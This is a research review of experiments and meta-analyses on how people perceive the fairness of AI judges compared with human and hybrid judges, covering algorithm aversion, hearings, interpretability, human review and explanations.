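Another proposed cause is the fear that a machine will overlook what is unusual about one's own case. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, calls this uniqueness neglect. It found that people were less willing to use a medical service, and would pay less for it, when the provider was automated rather than human. The resistance was stronger among people who thought of themselves as more unusual than others. It went away when the automated care was described as personalised, which is good evidence that the fear was at least part of the cause. Dietvorst's participants similarly thought that people were better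 than the model at treating each student individually, but in the larger of the two airline studies they rated the model slightly better at treating each state individually.

People may also object to machines making moral decisions at all. In Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), participants preferred human deciders in driving, medicine, war and law, even when the machine's decision turned out well. This preference was linked to their belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to an advisory role made it more acceptable. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) proposed that people object because they expect an AI system to decide by adding up consequences, even in cases where they think a principle should settle the matter. A defendant might object on this ground to a machine that lengthens his sentence to deter others.

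### Pooling the studies

The result of any one of these experiments might depend on its particular task, a problem that a meta-analysis reduces by averaging the results of many studies. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people consider whether AI is more capable than a human at making a decision and whether the decision requires personalisation, meaning attention to the individual's circumstances. Their *capability–personalisation framework* predicts appreciation when AI seems more capable and personalisation seems unnecessary, and aversion otherwise.

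The pooled results fit this account. People preferred AI where both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and preferred humans elsewhere (*d* = −0.50). If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.50 means that a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64 times in 100. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) says people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

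The framework covers the earlier explanations fairly well. Uniqueness neglect concerns personalisation, and doubts about machines at subjective tasks mostly concern capability. The framework also improves on the distinction between objective and subjective tasks. In supplementary analyses, Qin and colleagues sorted the same studies by how much logical reasoning the decision involved and whether it needed personalisation. People still slightly preferred humans for analytical decisions that needed no personalisation (*d* = −0.20), which suggests that a task's being logical is not enough if people doubt the machine's ability.

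But the studies in each category differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish that capability and personalisation cause the difference. Individual results also vary widely. In the favourable category, the 80% prediction interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67 with eight outliers removed. A new experiment on a task that AI does well and that needs no personalisation could therefore still find mild aversion.

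Qin and colleagues also looked for features of a study or its setting that go with larger or smaller effects (moderators). Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, for attitudes than for behaviour, in studies where each participant saw only one version, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with high education and internet use, which counts against the idea that aversion comes mostly from ignorance of technology.

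### Is the resistance fading?

Two other meta-analyses from 2025 report much smaller aversion, partly because they average over all kinds of task instead of separating out those that favour AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found an average of −0.21 across 440 effects from two decades of experiments. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found −0.15 across 287 effects from 136 studies. The middle half of these 287 effects ran from about −0.43 to 0.26, so a large minority showed appreciation.

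Both teams found that resistance is shrinking. In Li and colleagues' analysis, acceptance rises by 0.020 a year when other features of the studies are held constant. At that rate, an average of −0.15 would reach zero in seven or eight years. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was already close to zero in the most recent years they covered. The decline was clearest in what they call cognitive responses, such as judgments of how competent the AI is. This matters for AI judges because people may come to see a machine as competent and still believe it should not rule on anyone.

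The trend also means the older evidence is dated. The newest articles in Qin's analysis are from 2022, so almost all of its participants answered before conversational AI came into wide use. Results from more recent experiments are mixed in a way that fits the framework. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no aversion when people evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to for guidance in 30 situations. The students mostly chose AI for factual questions and humans for social and moral ones. Those with less trust in other people chose AI more often. However, the sample was small and mostly women of about 19.

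Some of the resistance may come from the studies' methods. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in studies that more closely resembled real life. Li and colleagues could hardly test this, because only 7 of their 287 effects came from real settings. They found that participants accepted AI more readily when they could earn something by performing well, and less readily when researchers measured behaviour rather than attitudes. Qin and colleagues found the same for behaviour. Unlike Li and colleagues, they also found a difference between studies that showed participants one version and studies that showed them both. Zehnle and colleagues found that people respond worst to AI with a body, but Qin and colleagues found that robots increase appreciation.

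How an algorithm is presented also affects whether people accept it. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and found an average improvement of 0.23. Changing the setting of the interaction worked best, at 0.55. They recommend, among other methods, telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective. Neither of these improves the algorithm itself, so a court could also use them to raise acceptance of a bad system.

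### Where rulings fall in the framework

Legal cases fall into more than one category. The table shows the pooled effects from the supplement to Qin's paper, with eight outliers removed, next to rulings that might belong in each category. The rulings are only illustrations, because the category depends on how people see the decision.

| Does AI seem more capable than a human? | Does the decision seem to need personalisation? | Pooled effect (*d*) | A ruling that might belong here |
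|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | Whether a camera lens has a smudge |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | Whether a defendant is too likely to reoffend to be released before trial |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | How long a first offender should spend in prison |
| No | No | −0.47 | What an ambiguous clause in a standard contract means |

John's refund is about as well suited to a machine as any case a court is likely to hear. The question is factual, software can compare his photographs with thousands of others, and the condition of the lens does not depend on who John is. But if the retailer admitted the smudge and refused the refund because John had missed the returns deadline, and John replied that he had been in hospital, he would want someone to consider his circumstances. The retailer might still see the dispute as a routine matter of dates, so the two parties could disagree about what kind of case it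 is.

Criminal sentencing is the opposite case. People expect a judge to consider the offender's history, motives and prospects, and many doubt that a machine can. The table suggests that better technology alone would do little to reduce this aversion. Where personalisation seems necessary, the pooled effect is no better when AI seems more capable (−0.43) than when it does not (−0.36). Proving that a sentencing system was more accurate than judges would address doubts about its capability, but not doubts about whether it can treat offenders as individuals.

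The fear of uniqueness neglect conflicts somewhat with the demand for consistency in Leventhal's list of criteria. A machine that treats every offender with the same record alike meets that demand, but people with this fear object to being treated that way. They may want a chance to explain why their case is different. If so, a hearing might reduce their objection more than a better model would.

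### Advice and imposed decisions

All of this assumes that findings about advice apply to rulings, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A person who receives advice can ignore it. The weight of advice measures how far people revise an estimate that remains theirs, and John has no such estimate to revise. He may have a view of the lens, but the arbitrator's view is the one that counts, and John cannot move it by 2 percentiles to make himself more comfortable. The finding that slight control restores acceptance therefore says more about a human judge who may depart from a machine's recommendation than about the person on whom the judge rules. (Officials in that position may also rely on a machine too much, which is a different problem.)

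Litigants also have different interests from the participants in the forecasting experiments. Those participants earned more if the forecasts were accurate, so they had reason to want the better forecaster, whereas a litigant wants to win. A buyer with a weak claim might rationally prefer a careless arbitrator to an excellent one, whether human or machine, and we could not infer from his choice whether he was averse to algorithms.

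The forecasts also had right answers, which participants could see. Dietvorst's effect depends on people noticing errors, and with many rulings nobody can be certain whether there was one. This uncertainty might reduce aversion to an AI judge, since its mistakes would often stay hidden, or increase it, if every losing party treats the loss as proof of a mistake. The advice experiments can't show which is right, because none of their participants lost a dispute that an algorithm decided.

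The meta-analysis by Li and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing AI systems that advise with systems that carry out decisions with little or no human intervention. Acceptance was 0.335 lower for systems that carry out decisions, a difference more than twice the size of the average aversion in their data. The studies behind that figure mostly concern products and services rather than courts, and they differ in more than the machine's role. Still, the direction of the difference is what one would expect if people object less to a machine giving advice than to it having the authority to decide.

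## Vignette experiments that compare human and AI judges

Besides the story about John Smith's camera, in which a human or an algorithm has the final say, Chen and colleagues wrote two stories about him set in criminal court. In the bail story, police find four pounds of marijuana in the trunk of John's car. He asks to stay out of jail until his trial because his family lives on his income, but he does not get bail. In the sentencing story, he robs a bank and waves a gun at a teller, who is in poor health and dies of a heart attack. He pleads guilty to manslaughter and asks for a lighter sentence because he did not intend her death, but he gets the maximum of fifteen years.

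The three cases need different kinds of judgment. A smudge on a lens can be observed directly, bail depends on predicting whether John will flee or reoffend, and a sentence depends partly on how much he is to blame. The stakes are also higher in the criminal cases. If people object to AI judges mainly because they think machines cannot make moral judgments, the human-AI fairness gap should be widest in sentencing.

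### What the participants read

Each participant read one story. Chen and colleagues described the human bail judges as very experienced and the bail algorithm as using advanced statistical and machine learning techniques. They described both as predicting risk very accurately. The judges and the algorithm already had information about John's background and previous convictions.

About half of the participants read that John had a hearing. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm could then evaluate his credibility and emotions. The other participants read that hearings sometimes take place but that John did not get one, and they read what he could have explained at a hearing. Because this version emphasizes that John missed something other people get, it may make him seem slighted, which could account for part of the measured benefit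 of a hearing.

Chen and colleagues also varied whether the decision was *interpretable*, meaning that people could see how the decider reached it. In the interpretable version, the decider used a flowchart, and anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered and how a different fact would have changed the result. In the other version, the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe simply. The experiment tested transparency rather than justification, because neither version gave John a reason for the ruling, such as why he seemed likely to flee.

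### The two studies

The average human-AI fairness gap of 0.466 points comes from the first study. Chen and colleagues ran it in September 2020 with 1,710 American participants, recruited with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.297 points and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.305. The table shows the average ratings for each story, calculated from the published regression.

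| Story | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gaps increase in the expected order, but the differences between them are not statistically significant. The story mattered much more than who decided. Participants thought an algorithm that sent John to prison for fifteen years was fairer than a human who refused him a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may see private arbitration as less fair than a public court. Readers may also sympathise more with a customer who has done nothing wrong than with a bank robber.

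The first study was too small to show reliably whether a hearing or an interpretable decision raises ratings of a human judge more than ratings of an algorithm. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second study in March 2021 with 5,086 participants, using only the bail story because its stakes were moderate and the decision did not depend too much on moral evaluation. Participants rated the algorithm 0.578 points lower than the human (*d* of about 0.33). A hearing added 0.287 points and an interpretable decision added 0.295, almost the same as in the first study. Roughly a fifth of the participants later misremembered whether John had had a hearing, so the effect of a hearing on people who read carefully may be larger.

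Chen and colleagues found no significant interaction in either study and concluded that people do not regard a hearing before an AI judge as meaningless. That conclusion seems right, but such a hearing may still help less than one before a human. In the first study, a hearing added 0.47 points for a human and 0.13 for an algorithm. In the second, it added 0.36 and 0.23. When the two studies are pooled and weighted by precision, a hearing adds about 0.17 points less for an algorithm, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.35. We would expect a modest difference like this if people value being heard partly as a sign of respect. Interpretability, by contrast, helped the algorithm slightly more in the first study and the human slightly more in the second.

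### Can better procedure make up for the gap?

Chen and colleagues propose *algorithmic offsetting*, which means giving an AI judge procedural features that raise its fairness ratings enough to cancel the penalty for being a machine. In the second study, the arithmetic works almost perfectly:

0.287 (hearing) + 0.295 (interpretable decision) − 0.578 (algorithm) = 0.004

An algorithm that holds a hearing and decides by a flowchart should therefore get about the same rating as a human who holds no hearing and whose reasoning nobody can follow. But this estimate adds effects averaged over both kinds of decider, and the hearing seems to help the algorithm a little less. Comparing the average ratings for each combination would be a better check. We can roughly reconstruct those averages from the published regressions if we assume that the benefits of a hearing and an interpretable decision are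 additive.

| Procedure | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing, not interpretable | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Hearing only | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Interpretable only | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Hearing and interpretable | 5.1 | 4.4 | 0.7 |

The human with neither feature and the algorithm with both still tie at 4.4. Chen and colleagues also report no statistically significant difference between these two groups. With about 630 people in each, the margin of error is around 0.2 points in either direction, so one could be slightly ahead, but a gap as large as 0.578 is very unlikely.

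The table also shows that the gap returns, at about 0.7 points, when the human judge holds the same hearing and uses the same flowchart. Better procedure raises the ratings of both the human and the algorithm, so it cannot close the gap between them when both follow it.

Chen and colleagues quote the law professor Eugene Volokh, who says we should ask whether AI judges are at least as fair as human judges, not whether they are perfectly fair. The answer depends on which human procedure the machine would replace. Suppose an overworked official now decides small claims from the papers alone and explains little. A machine that hears everyone might cost less than hiring enough officials to do the same, and people might think the new procedure no less fair than the old one. But if a court already hears both sides and explains its rulings, a machine has much less room to improve the procedure and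 so offset any loss in perceived fairness.

Each participant in the experiment saw only one of these procedures, so the tie is between the ratings of two separate groups. Someone who had to choose between a human judge without a hearing and an algorithm with one might still have a clear preference.

Using hearings and explanations to offset lower ratings of AI judges also has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues imagine a reckless driver who learns that a robot judge gives heavier fines to owners of flashy cars, so she paints her car black instead of red. An interpretable algorithm is easier to exploit like this if it relies on proxies, such as a car's colour, rather than on the conduct the law regulates, such as speeding. A dishonest court could also hold long hearings that never change a ruling, or publish reassuring but false explanations. Ratings might still rise, because participants in these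 experiments were told that the algorithm considered what John said and had no way to check.

### Why people rate the algorithm lower

Chen and colleagues used the second study's other ratings, such as accuracy and thoroughness, in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is due to an intermediate belief. If perceived accuracy explained the whole gap in perceived fairness, people who thought the human and the algorithm equally accurate would rate them equally fair.

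| Belief about the decider | Estimated share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 27.3% |
| Understanding of John's perspective | 12.0% |
| John's opportunity to speak | 2.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that people's preference for human judges comes more from expecting better decisions than from wanting a sympathetic listener. If so, evidence that an AI judge is more accurate could eventually eliminate or even reverse this preference. Engineers can also improve a system's accuracy more easily than they can give it empathy.

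But the analysis is exploratory and depends on strong assumptions. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned the decider, but not people's beliefs about its accuracy. Participants who disliked the idea of a robot judge may have rated it lower on every question, including accuracy. Participants also rated fairness first, so some may have chosen later answers that justified that rating. Chen and colleagues adjusted for participants' trust in legal authorities, which addresses one source of this problem, but someone may trust courts and still dislike computers.

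The study's design also helps explain the low figure for John's opportunity to speak. The story told participants whether John had a hearing, and equal numbers in the human and algorithm groups read that he did, so the two groups had little room to disagree about whether he could speak. Understanding was a better test of whether people want a human listener, and it accounted for 12%.

Perceived accuracy explained part of the gap, so participants must on average have thought the algorithm less accurate, even though they had read that both deciders were highly accurate. Many apparently did not believe what they had read, so some of the gap may be ordinary doubt about a machine's competence rather than algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

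### Does the kind of case matter?

*Algorithms in the court* reviews earlier studies with conflicting results. In some, people thought algorithms were less fair than humans, partly because algorithms lack intuition. In others, the difference depended on the task. The refund, bail and sentencing stories are not ideal for resolving this conflict because they differ in many ways at once.

Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, varied the complications within a single legal setting, divorce. Across two experiments, they asked 1,822 Americans to imagine that their own marriage had gone cold and that they and their partner had agreed to divorce. In the simple version, the couple shared everything equally. A technically complex version added matters such as a mortgage, an inheritance and unequal shares of property, while an emotionally complex version added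 details such as the partner's mental health problems. Participants found the two complex versions equally complicated. They then read that either an experienced local judge or a fully automated AI system would resolve the case.

Yalcin and colleagues measured trust by averaging ratings of how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable the judge seemed, on a scale from 1 to 9. In the second and larger experiment, participants gave the human judge 6.58 and the algorithm 5.65. The gap was larger for willingness to take the case to the local court, which they rated 8.3 for the human and 5.36 for the algorithm on a scale from 1 to 11 (*d* = 1.04). They preferred the human even though they expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper.

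Emotional complications lowered trust in the algorithm in both experiments, while technical complications did not. When Yalcin and colleagues pooled all three of their studies, with 3,039 participants, they again found that trust in the two judges depended on the kind of complexity. In the second experiment, trust in the human judge fell with both kinds of complication. The algorithm therefore seems to compare best in technically complex cases, because technical complexity lowers trust in the human judge somewhat and trust in the algorithm little or not at all.

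This effect is also very small. In the pooled data, the interaction between the type of judge and the kind of case accounted for 0.3% of the otherwise unexplained variation in trust (partial eta squared), compared with about 7% for whether the judge was human or an algorithm. The interaction did not appear in people's willingness to go to court, which was much lower for the algorithm in every version.

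In Chen's first study, the gap between human and AI judges was 0.20 points wider in the sentencing case than in the refund case (95% confidence interval about −0.25 to 0.65). The study could easily have missed a difference this small. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two gaps only if the true difference was at least about 0.65 points, which is larger than the average gap itself. People may therefore object considerably more to machines in sentencing, or the kind of case may not matter to them at all.

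The stories may also have hidden a real difference. Chen's participants read that the sentencing decision would take account of John's character, his history and any great personal stress. This may have reassured people who would otherwise expect a machine to overlook such things. Yalcin's participants read only that the AI system used legislation and case law, so they had more reason to worry about how it would handle a partner's illness. The effects of the other differences between Chen's stories could also have cancelled out. People might object more to a machine when the case calls for a moral judgment but less when the person it judges has pleaded guilty to a serious crime.

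Kim and Peng's *Do we want AI judges?* (2024), which Biały and colleagues include in their review, concerns the moral content of the case. It draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments rest on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One might expect people to rate an AI judge more favorably in cases about fairness, where they want equal treatment, than in cases about cruelty, where they may want a judge who can imagine what the victim felt.

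Kim and Peng also consider respondents from minority groups, who might prefer a computer for D'Amato's reasons if they expect prejudice from human judges. But two other American studies give this idea little support. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* compares Black, Hispanic and White participants and finds that people generally thought better of judges who relied on their own expertise than of judges who used AI for part or all of a decision. In a 2026 follow-up to the robot court experiments, Chen and colleagues found that adding a human reviewer closed the fairness gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. People who expect prejudice from courts may also expect it from software, especially if they know that developers often train it on past human decisions.

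### Experiments from the age of chatbots

When Chen and colleagues ran their studies, few people had talked to a machine that could hold a conversation. The algorithm in their vignettes makes predictions, and its hearing consists of a transcript. A language model could question John, reply to his answers and write an opinion. This might make the hearing seem more real and narrow the gap between human and AI judges. The model could also give fluent reasons that have little to do with how it reached the ruling, and readers might not notice.

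The preference for human judges has persisted since then. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 264 people evaluate a legal decision attributed to a human, an AI system or both together. Participants rated the AI judge as less fair in both its procedure and its treatment of people, known as interactional fairness. This result fits poorly with Chen's conclusion that accuracy and thoroughness matter most, although the low rating for treatment does not show that poor treatment caused the low rating for procedure.

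The experiment that most clearly involves language models had a different result. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey* describes how Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Kenyans about chatbots that work as law clerks. Participants thought an AI clerk's influence on legal outcomes was no less legitimate than a human clerk's. But a clerk assists a judge and does not decide the case, so we can infer little from the result about how people would judge a chatbot that rules on its own. Kenya also differs from the United States in ways that could matter, including its judiciary's willingness to experiment with technology. We cannot tell from this comparison whether the lack of a gap is due to the technology, the role or the country.

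Avery (2025), in *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority*, studied whether using AI weakens law's moral authority, an effect that fairness ratings can miss. People usually treat law as more than a set of orders. It may influence what they think is right and show them what others think is right. Avery calls this moral authority the law's "halo", a term from the law professor Donald Regan. In a survey and two experiments, he found that the more a court or legislature used AI, the less moral authority people gave to the resulting opinion or statute.

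If Avery is right, an accurate AI judge could settle John's dispute and still not do everything people expect of a court. John might agree that the lens is clean without feeling that he has learned anything from the ruling about how buyers and sellers should behave. This matters more in criminal sentencing, where a sentence is supposed to express public condemnation as well as set a number of years.

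Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether a machine's output should count as law even if it reproduces human legal reasoning perfectly. He calls problems such as bias and transparency "easy" because we can at least imagine how to solve them. In his view, an operation is equally correct whether a surgeon or a robot performs it, but law's authority may depend on people having deliberated about it. Many people in his experiments reacted as though it does, but their reactions don't prove the claim and may change once people are used to AI in courts.

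### Reading about a judge and facing one

Participants in most of these experiments have no stake in the outcome. Chen's participants judge John's treatment from the outside, while Yalcin's imagine themselves in the case, which is still very different from going through a real divorce. Both groups prefer the human. Yalcin and colleagues cite work by Ayelet Sela (2018) on online dispute resolution, in which people gave their views after the process. They thought the procedure was fair when software acted as a mediator, which helps the parties reach an agreement, but not when it acted as an arbitrator and imposed a decision. The preference for human deciders is therefore probably not just an effect of reading vignettes.

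Another limitation is that John loses in every version of the refund story. Studying losing parties makes sense, because courts most need their acceptance. But a loser looks for someone to blame, and a machine is easy to blame, so the gap between ratings of human and AI judges could be smaller among winners. Chen and colleagues could have also asked how fair the ruling looked from the retailer's side. Losing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because participants in Yalcin's study trusted the algorithm less even though the story did not reveal the outcome.

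Participants also read in the stories that the judge is highly accurate, which no reliable source tells real litigants. Litigants form an impression from their own cases, the news and what their lawyers say. They may also see an AI judge make an obvious mistake, and seeing mistakes is what led Dietvorst's participants to abandon a forecasting model. Chen's participants never learn whether the lens really had a smudge, so they cannot tell whether the ruling was right. Their ratings describe a first impression of a system they were told is accurate, and experience could make that impression better or worse.

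On average, the Americans in these studies thought an AI judge acceptable but worse than a human one. The algorithm's average rating in Chen's second study was about 4.2, just above the middle of the scale, and trust in the algorithm was also above the midpoint in both of Yalcin's experiments. Chen and colleagues warn that people elsewhere may disagree, and Yalcin and colleagues suggest that algorithms may earn more trust where courts have a bad reputation. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decision-making as more useful than human experts for important judicial decisions. However, usefulness is not the same as fairness, and people might prefer a machine for many reasons besides their country's courts.

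Finally, nobody in these experiments had to obey a ruling, and fairness ratings are only weak evidence of whether people would. Yalcin's question about going to court comes closer to measuring behaviour, and it produced the largest difference between the two judges. But participants could refuse the algorithm without consequences. A real couple usually needs an official decision to divorce, so if their local court used only an algorithm, they might have to accept it or stay married.

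## Experiments on human judges who use a machine's recommendation

In the criminal courts that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges who get advice from software still make the decisions, but a defendant may wonder how much of the work the judge did. Researchers have therefore added hybrid procedures to their vignettes, in which a judge advised by software either studies the case closely or barely looks at it.

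### Brief and thorough review

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published a follow-up to their robot court experiments with Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Some read about a human who decided without an algorithm, some about an algorithm that decided without human oversight, and the rest about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. In the two versions with a human judge, the judge reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly.

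The experiment also varied the judge's effort in the human version, which was a good idea. Without that comparison, we could not tell whether any dislike of a hybrid court with a hurried judge was due to the machine or the hurry.

As in 2022, participants thought the algorithm was less fair than the human. But the hybrid procedure eliminated this gap, even when the judge's review was brief. The study was large enough to rule out a big difference in perceived fairness between the hybrid and human procedures, though a small one is possible. If the five versions had equal numbers of readers, and ratings were as spread out as in 2022, the margin of error for the difference between any two versions would be about 0.14 points, less than a third of the gap in the first robot court study.

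Smaller studies have had similar results. Demir and colleagues found that people rated hybrid decisions about as fair as human ones, though their experiment was small and could have missed a modest difference. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a 2018 experiment by Simmons, in which 600 participants rated bail decisions as equally fair whether or not the judge used a "computer program".

If people disliked AI judges only because they expected more mistakes, a brief review by a human judge should have helped only to the extent that they thought it would correct those mistakes. Perhaps they mainly want a person to be able to overrule the machine. Dietvorst's forecasters were also satisfied with token control, although they held it themselves rather than relying on a judge. A defendant gains a person he might persuade and can blame if the ruling is wrong.

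### When the human usually doesn't look

Three years earlier, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach had found that the amount of human involvement does matter. They recruited 1,598 Americans through an online marketplace for paid tasks and showed each three stories about public officials. In one, police predict where violent assaults will happen and decide whether to search everyone in a small area. In the others, a school board decides whether to admit an applicant, and an immigration authority decides where a refugee should live.

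Each participant read about the same one of four procedures in all three stories:

- An official analyses the case and decides without an algorithm.
- An algorithm analyses the case, and the official always does a separate analysis before deciding.
- An algorithm analyses the case, and the official usually relies on it alone but sometimes does a separate analysis.
- An algorithm analyses the case and decides, and no official can override it.

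Participants did not learn how any case turned out. They rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7, with these averages:

| Procedure | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm, human always analyses | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, human sometimes analyses | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

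The algorithm combined with an official who always analyses the case as well scored highest, 0.31 points above the human alone (*d* of about 0.2). The algorithm combined with an official who only sometimes analyses the case scored about the same on average as the human alone, and the difference was not statistically significant.

On average, occasional human analysis closed about 80% of the gap in perceived fairness between the algorithm alone and the human alone. In school admissions it closed only about a third, and participants rated this procedure significantly less fair than the human one. The admissions result matters for courts because an admissions board hears one person and then makes a decision about that person, which makes it more like a court than the police in the first story are. In the policing story there was no gap to close, since people thought a police officer's unaided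 decision was no fairer than an algorithm's. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that this may reflect a loss of trust in the police after events such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

These participants were sensitive to the amount of human work, while those in the 2026 experiments were not. One likely reason is that the two studies described limited human involvement differently. A judge who conducts a brief review still looks at John's case, but an official who only sometimes does an analysis may never look at it, and John cannot tell whether his case was analyzed. People may be satisfied with a little scrutiny as long as every case gets some. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two studies also concern different decisions.

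Participants expected the algorithm with full human analysis to be the most accurate, which explains part of its lead. But they thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human alone, even though they expected the two to be about equally accurate. This counts against the idea from the 2022 experiments that doubts about accuracy are a large part of the problem. It also suggests that a court could not close the fairness gap just by publishing its software's success rate.

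Even the fully automated procedure included a human interview, by the school board for school applicants and by a case manager for refugees, before the algorithm took over. An applicant who dealt only with a machine might object more. But people do not seem to object only on their own behalf. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want each procedure if it affected them personally and whether they would want it for the general public, and found no apparent difference.

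### Race and politics

A human reviewer reassures some people more than others. The gap remained among Black liberals in the 2026 experiments, and Chen and colleagues report that Black participants rated the hybrid courts less fair than White participants did.

Adding a judge to the algorithm does little for Black liberals, but it does not follow that Black participants object most to machines. In September 2025, when they had run only one of the two experiments, Chen and colleagues reported that the gap between the human court and the algorithm persisted among Black participants but was significantly smaller than among White participants. Invented numbers show how both results can hold. Suppose White participants rate the human court 5.0, the algorithm 4.4 and the hybrid 5.0, while Black liberals rate them 4.6, 4.3 and 4.4. The hybrid closes the whole gap for White participants but only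 a third of it for Black liberals, whose gap was smaller to begin with.

A judge who can override a recommendation can do so in either direction, so people who expect prejudice may fear that the judge will use this power against them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people given an algorithm's advice on bail were more likely to depart from it in ways that hurt Black defendants and helped white ones. Anyone who knows of such results could reasonably see the human as the weak point of a hybrid court. But race alone cannot explain the pattern in the 2026 experiments, because the gap closed among conservatives.

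The identity of the human decision-maker also seems to matter. In a 2021 experiment by Miller and Keiser, described by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when they had seen a picture suggesting that the local force employed too few Black officers. The study of judges' AI tools that compared Black, Hispanic and White Americans also found Black participants more favourable to AI use, although participants generally preferred judges to rely on their own expertise.

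Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own data are harder to interpret. Across the procedures, Black participants gave higher fairness ratings than others and expected more accurate decisions. Their expected accuracy averaged 5.65, against 4.75 for others. For the algorithm alone, the averages were 5.34 and 4.68, so Black participants rated it higher than others did, but further below their own average. Republicans gave higher fairness ratings than Democrats, and people who supported neither party gave the lowest. These differences apply to official procedures of every kind, and they may have more to do with trust in government than with views about algorithms.

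### Human-washing

Suppose a court buys bail software that wrongly treats unpaid phone bills as a sign that a defendant will flee, and the public thinks the software is less fair than the judges it replaced. The court responds by having a judge approve each recommendation, but gives her only two minutes per case. If she approves them all, a defendant with unpaid phone bills still stays in jail for the same bad reason, but the experiments suggest that many people would now think his treatment as fair as an ordinary judge's. This is the human-washing that worries Chen and colleagues. If people gave higher fairness ratings only for careful review, the court would have to review cases carefully to get those ratings.

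Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that their participants' favourite procedure saves no human labour, because the official still analyses every case. Having the official analyse only some cases saves labour, and participants rated this, on average, about as fair as what governments do now. A court administrator who considered only cost and average ratings would choose it.

Laws that require a human in the process could make this worse or better. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, nobody should be subject to a fully automated decision, with some exceptions. If a human's signature were enough to satisfy such a rule, the rule would encourage human-washing. It would do more good if it required the human to have the time, information and authority to disagree with the machine, and if somebody checked how often the human disagreed.

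Not every brief review is human-washing, though. A judge may need only a minute to notice that the software has confused John with another defendant, and she can answer for the decision afterwards. If the software is good, most cases may need little scrutiny. (Skitka's flight simulations do give reason to doubt that reviewers catch errors in practice.) The experiments also measured only reactions to a short description. In a real court, defence lawyers and journalists would have reason to find out if the judge never disagreed with the software.

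### Giving reasons

Like a human reviewer, individualised reasons can narrow the fairness gap between human and automated decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, found that sufficiently individualised reasons raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human decisions, which largely mitigated the gap. The flowchart in the robot court experiments did not help the algorithm more than the human judge, probably because a flowchart shows how a system treats everybody, while individualised reasons show that it considered the particular person. If so, individualised reasons address the fear of uniqueness neglect, which a human judge is less likely to arouse.

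Explanations also seem to make people more accepting of hybrid procedures. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study by researchers in Dublin who asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a case in which the court had used AI. Each participant read an explanation of how the AI worked, an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, or no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of its recommendation.

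Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This result fits Lind and Tyler's relational theory better than the 2022 experiments did, although it is open to the same doubts as any mediation analysis. The press release reports no comparison with a judge who worked without AI, so we cannot tell from the study whether explanations closed a gap between the two kinds of judge.

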